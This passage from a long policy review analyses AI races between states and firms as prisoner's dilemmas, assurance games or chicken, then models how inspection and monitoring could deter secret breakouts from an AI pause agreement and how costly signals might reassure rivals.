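Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both states then take fewer precautions because each one's care removes only part of the danger, and this free riding makes the race even more dangerous. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, however, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

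### Five ways to make cooperation easier

These models let a team choose any level of caution. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) returns to the simple choice between cooperating and defecting, and lists five factors that would lead competing AI companies to cooperate on safety. These factors match the conditions Jervis gave for cooperation between states.

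| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher estimate of the chance that the rival will restrain | A company shows outsiders how it tests its models |
| Shared upside | C rises | Customers pay more when the whole industry is safe |
| Low exposure | S rises | A company that delays a release keeps most of its customers |
| Low advantage | T falls | A regulator fines a company that skips tests |
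| Shared downside | R falls | Courts make all careless companies pay for accidents |

The factors affect one another. For instance, if a company learns that its rival now has less to gain from defecting, it has more reason to trust the rival and is more likely to show restraint itself. Distrust can build in the same way. Close competition between the leaders discourages cooperation because it raises T and makes each of them doubt the other.

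Chicken is the exception, because a party that is sure its rival will give way has every reason to race.

Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also want to be first to market, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive. Governments could lower T and R for AI companies in the same way. States have no regulator, so an agreement between them has to rely more on trust, the benefits of mutual restraint, and protection for a state that shows restraint when others do not.

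### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs that lead people to favour a race. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds these beliefs, which they do not defend, should expect a race to be disastrous, for three reasons.

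The first is war, because a nuclear power that sees its rival about to gain such an advantage has reason to sabotage or bomb the project before it is complete. The leader can escape this danger only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, do not know about the project, or think they can still win. But rivals who do not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to race them. Secrecy is unlikely because data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to hide. And if the rivals think they can win, the race must be close, which leaves no time for safety.

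The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap in ability. A sudden leap would also leave researchers the least time to develop ways to control the system, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system able to defeat every army.

Even a state that survived both dangers might lose its political system. The few people controlling the superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, and could stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

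In their numerical example, C is 10, T is 2, R is 1 and S is 0. A party with these payoffs should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. The threshold is this low because they assume that racing together is almost as bad as restraining alone. A government that thought it had a good chance of winning a race safely might put T at 8 and R at 7. It would still prefer mutual restraint, but it would need to think its rival was at least 78% likely to restrain.

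Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears a race might still join it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

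Their argument is strong against people who expect superintelligence to bring sudden and total victory. It is weaker against those who expect AI to bring a large advantage that falls well short of such a victory. Such an advantage could still be worth racing for, and the dangers of war and loss of control would be smaller.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Critics of a moratorium often point out how much a country would lose by stopping alone. Roussel and colleagues quote a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a reason to think S, the payoff from stopping alone, is low, but S is also low in an assurance game. To show that the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, the critics would also have to show that a country whose rival has stopped does better by racing than by stopping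 too.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make an argument of this kind in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. Work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) slows the growth of capability. A state that slows down therefore loses security whatever its rival does, and both states do as little alignment work as they can. Catalini and colleagues leave disaster out of the payoff because they treat it as a more distant risk than defeat.

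Suppose a state that restrains reaches a capability of 1 and one that races reaches 2. If ψ is 1.5, then T is 0.5, C is −0.5, R is −1 and S is −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, racing is still each state's best choice, but R is 1 and C is only 0.5, so a mutual race leaves both states better off than mutual restraint and there is no dilemma. On this measure of security, mutual restraint is better than a mutual race only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a state minds its rival's gains more than it values equal gains of its own.

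The conclusion also depends on leaving out the risk of disaster. Suppose racing, by one state or both, creates a risk of disaster that lowers each state's expected payoff by 1.2. With ψ at 1.5, C stays at −0.5 and T falls to −0.7, so mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for both. R and S also fall by 1.2, to −2.2 and −3.2, so each state still wants to race if the other does. This makes the rivalry an assurance game. The argument for a prisoner's dilemma therefore works only if leaders think the risk of disaster is small or ignore it because it seems remote. Some may well do so, but that is an assumption about their beliefs and does not follow from the formula.

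### How beliefs change the game

The next table extends the earlier calculation to show that small changes can turn one game into another. Mutual restraint is again worth 0.5, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −5. Only the believed chance of disaster and the value of a safe win change.

| Chance of disaster if one races | Chance of disaster if both race | Value of a safe win | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
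| 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.23 | −0.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 15% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.33 | −0.75 | Assurance game |
| 5% | 20% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.60 | −0.25 | Chicken |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.25 | Assurance game |
| 15% | 15% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game if the chance of disaster rises, as before, or if the value of victory falls from 1 to 0.7. If the danger comes mainly from two sides racing at once, the game becomes chicken, and each side hopes the other will give way. The last row shows that a government that values victory highly enough can accept the 15% risk and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

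Fear of defeat has a different effect from desire for victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. If a government in the second row considered defeat as bad as a disaster, at −5, it would still prefer mutual restraint, because a lone racer in this example is never defeated. But it would have to be 86% sure that its rival would show restraint before doing so itself, instead of 52%.

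The more detailed model by Roussel and colleagues gives similar results. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with a 15% risk, their formulas yield a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from a disaster would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, and above that each does best to pause whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Anyone who thinks that losing control of superintelligence could mean human extinction would probably put the harm above the lower limit.

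Rivals can also move from one game to another as the technology advances. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits grow with their own technology and shrink with their rival's. As the leading firm develops its technology further, it also creates a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 5% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. The firm carries on even if its rival has stopped. Later, a month of work might raise profits by only 2% and carry a 5% chance of disaster. The firm would then like to stop if its rival did, but stopping alone would cost it profits without removing the danger.

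Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop no later than the point where both would prefer to stop. If each instead suspects that the other might never stop, and sees it stop only after a delay, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, the firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

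Some industry leaders have said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused, which suggests an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, since it gains when others hold back.

### Disputed assumptions

All these models treat a state or company as a single player with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments contain many people playing their own games. A race could therefore be bad for a country but attractive to the people who decide whether to join it. An American president who faces an election within four years may care more about looking strong than about a risk that will outlast the presidency. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a harm may appeal to officials who expect to hold that power.

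Rivals may also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose one government believes the first row of the table and the other believes the second. The first will race whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will race too, because it expects −0.33 from racing and −0.75 from holding back. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race, even if both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so the more cautious government has a strong interest in sharing its evidence of danger with its rival.

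The value of a lead is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the advantages of being first. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. In that case, a party that restrains itself loses less if its rival cheats, and has time to respond. But the same assumption weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument, because a rival is less likely to start a war over a lead it can close.

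Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued that AI development need not be an arms race and that calling it one may help to cause one. Her warning fits the assurance game well, because officials who keep hearing that their rival will race no matter what will think it less likely to hold back, and may start racing themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make states take needless risks by convincing them that cutting corners will decide the outcome. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. In a true prisoner's dilemma, more hopeful language would change little, so it is important to find out which game the rivals are in before assuming the worst.

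### How autonomous weapons differ

In most of these models, the rivals compete for a prize that one side wins once. Autonomous weapons are more likely to bring a series of smaller advantages. A better drone swarm may win a battle or force an enemy to spend more on air defence, but the enemy can then copy the swarm or find a countermeasure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect even bitter rivals to take few safety risks over a new fighter jet or tank, because losing such a race is only slightly worse than winning it. The same is probably true of many autonomous weapons. Katzke and Futerman leave military drones out of their proposed treaty on superintelligence and suggest that separate agreements might cover them.

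Smaller gains leave a restrained state less exposed, and repeated rounds let it retaliate. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, a state's yearly payoff is 4 if it races alone (T), 3 if both states show restraint (C), 2 if both race (R) and 1 if it alone shows restraint (S). If either state defects, both race in every later year. The defector then gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in each later year, so it does at least as well by complying if the chance of the contest continuing each year is at least one half. This assumes that the other state notices the defection within a year.

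Fear of a shared disaster, however, does less to restrain states from building autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that fails may kill soldiers or civilians, but it is unlikely to destroy both the country that built it and its enemy. T therefore tends to stay above C, as in an ordinary arms race, and restraint must depend more on reciprocity. The main exception is the danger that two autonomous forces start or escalate a war before their commanders can stop them. That danger arises chiefly when both sides deploy such weapons, so it could turn the contest into chicken.

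The larger number of possible builders also makes restraint harder, because their rivalries overlap. A bargain between any two of them could fail because of a third. India, for example, might give up a weapon if Pakistan did, but still want it against China, which might want it against the United States.

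## Models of verification: how much monitoring deters a secret breakout

The threat of retaliation can deter a state from defecting only if its rival would notice the defection in time. A state that has stopped building a weapon therefore needs verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping their agreement. It most fears a breakout, a defection that usually starts in secret and aims at a decisive advantage before others can respond. Game theorists have tried to work out how much monitoring would make a breakout not worth the risk, and whether both sides would accept that much.

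### What happens after detection

In January 1961, when most of the debate on disarmament was about how to detect violations, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He warned that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). A government thinking of cheating will also ask whether it can discourage, evade or absorb the reaction. Iklé had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government from cheating only if the government fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

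Some military responses merely restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. Iklé expected these to deter little, because a cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In a punitive response, the injured state might abandon restraint altogether and try to outspend the cheater, which would then have to fear ending up weaker than before. But the injured state would have to pay for the extra arms and risk a faster arms race, and Iklé doubted that governments would do so when they had other policies to protect.

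Roberts adds that a violation may threaten only some of a treaty's parties, leaving the rest with little reason to act, and that this problem grew as treaties gained members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's breach of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

### How likely detection has to be

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, define an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a simple version. A state that complies gets 0. If it cheats and escapes detection, it gains *g*. If the inspector catches it, it loses *b*. With a detection probability of *q*, cheating yields (1 − *q*)*g*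 − *qb* on average, so the state does better to comply when

*q* > *g* / (*g* + *b*)

In the notation of the payoff table, a defector gains T − C if undetected and loses C − R if detection leads both sides to race again. The probability of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore (T − C)/(T − R). With T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching a cheater. If a breakout could win the contest, raising T to 22, they would need a 95% chance. Punishment that cut the cheater's payoff to −18 would lower the requirement to 47.5%, provided the injured state would carry it out.

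The formula also qualifies Iklé's remark about tails. Returning to the race leaves a cheater no worse off only if it was gaining nothing from the agreement. A state that values mutual restraint much more than a mutual race loses a lot even if the only consequence is that the race resumes.

Inspections can also make cheating less valuable, as *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) points out. For instance, a government that expects surprise visits might have to spread a secret programme across small sites where work goes slowly.

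Inspecting a state that is complying can only produce a false accusation, which harms both sides, so an inspector who trusts the state has a reason not to inspect. The state can then sometimes cheat undetected. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector avoids this problem by credibly announcing in advance that it will always inspect, and by accepting just enough false alarms to make cheating unprofitable. Compliance then becomes an equilibrium. An inspection regime that needs a new political decision before each visit loses this advantage.

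The timing of inspections also matters. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of each year uncovers any cheating, and a cheater's gain grows with the time it remains undetected. Deterrence requires a penalty at least equal to a full year's gain. A perfect extra inspection halfway through the year limits the undetected period to six months, so a penalty equal to half a year's gain is enough. If the inspectors choose the date of the extra inspection at random and the state cannot tell whether it has already taken place, a cheater can expect to remain undetected for at most about 4.4 months on average.

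That average is useful if the gain builds up steadily, but much less reassuring if everything depends on a deadline. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point when responding no longer helps. Detection after that is useless as a basis for retaliation.

### Repeated play and the decisive first move

The folk theorem, a group of results in game theory, shows when the threat of a renewed race can sustain restraint between rivals that interact repeatedly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* summarises the conditions Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin gave in 1986: the players must care enough about the future and detect and punish defections well enough.

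In the earlier example with yearly payoffs (T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2), the threat worked if the contest had at least a 50% chance of continuing each year and detection took one year. If detection takes *n* years and *δ* is the yearly chance of continuing, complying is at least as good as defecting when

*δ*^*n* ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 1/2

*δ* must be at least 79% if detection takes three years and at least 87% if it takes five. Even slow detection can therefore sustain restraint in a long rivalry, unless the early defector gains something it can keep.

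Suppose detection takes one year, but there is a chance *x* that the breakout has settled the contest by then, leaving the defector with 4 every year. The condition becomes *δ*(1 − *x*) ≥ 1/2. If *x* is 25%, the contest must have at least a 67% chance of continuing each year. If *x* is above 50%, no value of *δ* is high enough, because a defector who cares more about the future also gives more weight to the years it expects to spend as the winner.

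*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares possible AI agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement might rely on limits built into the chips. If one side had secretly learned to defeat those limits, the other might discover the cheating at once but still lose time working out how to unlock its own chips.

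### Inspection that exposes secrets

More monitoring may not solve these problems, because inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show the visitors how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main obstacle to limits on arms.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. A successful attempt reveals itself, and monitoring uncovers an unsuccessful one with probability τ. An agreement saves the two sides a total of *V* by sparing them an arms race or war. The monitoring state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance, and withdraw it if it discovers cheating. Leaving out discounting of the future, a deal can keep the first state from arming if

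[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*V* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where *G* is how much better off the state would be newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain from the attempt. The faster a state can arm, and the more the new weapon would change the balance of power, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is lower for a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons than for a total ban, because hidden weapons matter most when the other side has none. It is also easier to meet for warships than for equally powerful cyber weapons, since warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods.

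The security requirement sets a maximum level of inspection. Above it, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own arms, than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but inspection that achieves more than 40% reveals too much, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

If inspections exposed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating would only start the contest the two sides would have had without a deal. This assumes the deal has not slowed the other side's response. A state that has closed its factories or dispersed its researchers may need months to restart, so the result applies better to a promise not to start building than to a halt to work already under way.

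Iraq illustrates the trade-off. In the 1990s it obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because visits to presidential palaces and security offices could help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off. One case is not enough to establish this, but captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of his motives.

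How serious the problem is depends on what else inspectors would find at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be milder in an open society where civilian firms own the relevant facilities than in a closed one where the army owns them. Large data centres are hard to hide, but they may hold commercial secrets and intelligence work alongside the training runs that inspectors want to check. Autonomous weapons look even harder to verify, because a drone that waits for human approval may be physically identical to one that does not, and examining its software could reveal how to defeat it.

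A neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and keep out spies, but American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Better sensors could also let each side check more from outside, reducing the need for inspectors.

### The price of deterring an AI breakout

Coe and Vaynman treat the money spent on inspectors as negligible compared with the cost of arming. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* instead assumes that monitoring uses up resources but exposes no secrets. In this model, two countries will pause frontier AI only if the pause is worth more to them than the resources spent monitoring it.

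One country leads and the other is six months behind. During a pause both stop making their systems more capable and continue safety research. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and each gets half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out everything except the costs, so the payoffs are:

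- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries race.

Now let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret programme, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing within the window is e^(−*mw*). In that case the breakout succeeds and yields T. If they do find something, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets R. A breakout is no better than compliance if

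e^(−*mw*)T + (1 − e^(−*mw*))R ≤ C

Solving for *m* gives the deterrence bound, the least monitoring that removes the temptation:

*m* ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / *w* = ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months.

The participation bound is the most monitoring that both countries will pay for. Each unit costs each country 27, and a country accepts the agreement only if C − 27*m* is at least R:

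*m* ≤ (C − R) / 27 = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056

A voluntary agreement needs a value of *m* that satisfies both conditions. As the response window *w* shortens, the deterrence bound rises until it meets the participation bound at *w* = 0.383 × 27/1.5, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, any *m* high enough to deter a breakout is too high for the agreement to be worth joining.

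Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. At the threshold, a breakout still has a 68% chance of succeeding because inspectors do not catch it within the window. A government with the assumed payoffs does not try it, because the risk of its payoff falling from 2.5 to 1.0 offsets the chance of it rising to 3.2. But its rival might want more protection. Holding the chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would accept. Even under the most intensive monitoring that both would accept, a breakout at the start has a 51% chance of success.

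The result also depends on how much a government wants to win. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4 to each country instead of 3.2, the critical window would be about 12.5 months, and no agreement could begin. Even with enough monitoring, both countries race if each expects the other to.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan sets the time available to respond to a follower's breakout equal to the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries. Copying slows as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

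In a simplified version with constant research speeds, catch-up time equals ln(1 + *u*)/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the initial speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research. With *f* at 0.133 and *u* at 3.9, catching up takes about 12 months.

During the pause, neither country trains stronger models, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as it could at the start. This halves *u* and shortens catch-up time to about 8 months. After two years, *u* falls to a quarter of its original value and catch-up time to about 5 months. The full model gives catch-up times of 8.61 months after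 one year and 5.74 months after two.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A mutual race is worth 1.0, so both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring needed at month 24. Voluntary cooperation is no longer possible after month 18.9, when catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months, even though the leader's visible lead is the same then as on the first day.

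A fixed standard of inspection can fail for the same reason. Suppose negotiators agree that inspectors must uncover any violation within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. If the follower begins a secret programme at month 12 and the inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

An agreement could tighten the standard over time, or end the pause before the window becomes too short. It could also limit the growth of compute. Gan treats that growth as given, but in the model only this growth shortens catch-up time during a pause, so freezing it would stop the window from shrinking. Inspectors would then have to count chips as well as monitor how each country used them.

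### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

The next table changes one assumption at a time. An agreement can begin only if a breakout at the start would take at least the minimum time in the third column.

| Change from the main example | Time a breakout needs at the start (months) | Minimum for an agreement (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
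| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 12.0 | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |
| Equal rivals, 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.89 | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 6.89 | Never |

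Cheaper monitoring helps because each country can afford more of it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. A breakout started after that would not succeed before the scheduled restart.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by about a third if the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify it. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10% risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. That reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each country will pay for monitoring, and the two effects together add more than six months. The gain disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

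When rivals are nearly equal, each has less time to respond to the other's breakout. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement can start at the original cost of monitoring, but one can at half that cost. If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement is then possible only if the cheater needs a substantial lead for its breakout to be decisive.

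The follower in the main example is weak. It gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, and its own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute could produce. Gan derives both figures, rather than measuring them, from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time suggested by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If copying supplied 61% of the follower's progress, the last possible month would be 8.0, and at 41% it would be 2.5. A government that knows little about its rival's research therefore cannot tell how long a pause would be safe.

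In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day and went unanswered for 36 months would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower would therefore gain little from cheating unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for an attack.

### Safety rules and threats that backfire

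Some ways for the leading country to slow its own AI companies without an agreement can raise the total risk if the follower keeps racing. Gan considers a risk ceiling, which slows development enough to keep the estimated monthly chance of catastrophe below a limit. The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own programme from 75% to 65% when the follower is left out of the calculation, but with the follower racing it raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes researchers work with older models cuts the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the combined risk to 87%.

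Both rules delay the leader mostly late in development, when the systems are most dangerous. That gives the follower, which has done less safety research, time to reach the same level. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout, the combined risk falls to 41%. If the follower must still get through its own risky period, the risk is 86%.

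A severe risk of catastrophe can also undermine deterrence. Once inspectors report a breakout, the paused country chooses between racing, which yields R, and waiting, which yields S. In the main example it restarts, because R is 1.0 and S is only 0.6. That example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the risk is 80% in Gan's simulation of AI development. With an 80% risk, R falls to 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, while S cannot fall below 0. The country would then rather let its rival win than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. A rival that knows this has no reason to fear detection, like a driver in a game of chicken who knows the other will swerve.

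The threat to restart matters only if the rival would otherwise want to break out. In the simulation, a completed 36-month pause leaves a 2.3% risk. With that figure and the same values for survival and control, the rival prefers to break out (T exceeds C) only if the chance of catastrophe when one country races is below about 29%. The threat therefore matters most when it is fairly safe for one country to race but very dangerous for two to do so.

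Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In the simulation, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. The pause would therefore have to last through its first half-year without this form of deterrence. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth much less. Cooperation is then possible only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In both cases, cooperation is possible for far less time than in the main example.

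All these dates illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan's values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The model covers one round of decisions, with no renegotiation or renewal, though repeated renewal could make cooperation easier by giving each country more to lose. It also assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real governments would have to decide whether an ambiguous report justified ending the pause.

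The model also omits the harm to a country when inspections expose its secrets. Suppose inspections revealed secrets worth 0.3 to each country, whether or not it later complied. The temptation to cheat would not change, but the most monitoring that each would accept would fall from 0.056 to 0.044 findings a month. The critical window would lengthen to 8.6 months, and cooperation would end at about month 12.

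## Proposals for reassuring, rewarding and punishing rivals

Inspectors can tell a government that its rival is complying, but the rival may still have good reasons to cheat later. Several proposals try to remove those reasons by reassuring, rewarding or punishing the rival.

### Signals that a hostile state would not send

A hostile state can promise restraint as easily as a benign one, so Andrew Kydd proposes costly signals, which are gestures that only a trustworthy state would make.

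A gesture can show that a state is benign only if a hostile state would be less willing to make it. Suppose a benign state has the payoffs of an assurance game (C = 4, T = 3, R = 2, S = 1) and a hostile one has those of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, C = 3, R = 2, S = 1). If its rival trusts it, the benign state gains 2 by moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint, and the hostile state gains 2 by moving from a mutual race to racing alone. Both would give up 1 to win the rival's trust and neither would give up 3, so the rival cannot tell them apart by whether they burn money. Scrapping the ships needed for an invasion might lower the benign state's payoff by 0.5 and the hostile state's by 2.5, because only the hostile state planned to use them. Since each state gains 2 from being trusted, only the benign state would then scrap its ships.

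*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to an American lead in AI. Rivals may fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against any opponent, and may attack before it does. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may not be possible, but fear of it could be enough to start a war. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They call this restraint, although the United States could keep building more powerful AI. A credible assurance would raise S for a rival that held back, since falling behind would no longer put its existence at risk.

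In their model, a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. Suppose the state would lose 10 if its rival launched a preventive war, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would spend up to 10 on a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 60, because the gesture would both prevent the war and leave it free to dominate later. An aggressive state would therefore match anything a restrained state spent.

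A penalty for breaking the promise can work better. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive state keeps its word, so its rival no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces. Breaking a public pledge carries such a penalty because it damages a state's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world might not need a good reputation.

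Patell and Guest therefore consider putting assets in escrow, where a third party holds them as security. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Weaker measures would be easier to adopt, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, or requiring consultation with Congress before a first strike. More speculatively, engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or that shut down outside a permitted area. Location limits could suit autonomous weapons, because a weapon can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

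The main objection is that AI could make today's penalties trivial. Chips that are valuable now might matter little to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and that country might take them back by force. Leaders are also replaced, and power may change those who remain. Patell and Guest accept that a rival certain that the United States would dominate and had hostile intent would be very hard to reassure, but they think real governments will be less certain. Suppose a rival would lose 30 units in a preventive war and 100 if dominated, so that it attacks when it puts the chance of domination above 30%. If it sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it and a 60% chance that the United States would use that advantage to dominate, the overall chance is about 34%. Lowering only the last estimate to 50% reduces the overall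 chance to 28%, so the rival does not attack.

Rivals also have to read a signal as it was meant. After the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reported that Chinese experts saw the same aim of containing China in the calls to slow down and in the refusals to stop. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can safely run its AI research below full speed while still deploying AI, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not its research lead of a few months. If this is right, S is higher for the United States than many officials fear, and slowing down alone is safer. But this argument, made to reassure Americans, could strengthen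 Chinese suspicion. A slowdown that sacrifices little is also a weak signal, because a country bent on dominance could make the same choice.

### Promises that bind only if others join

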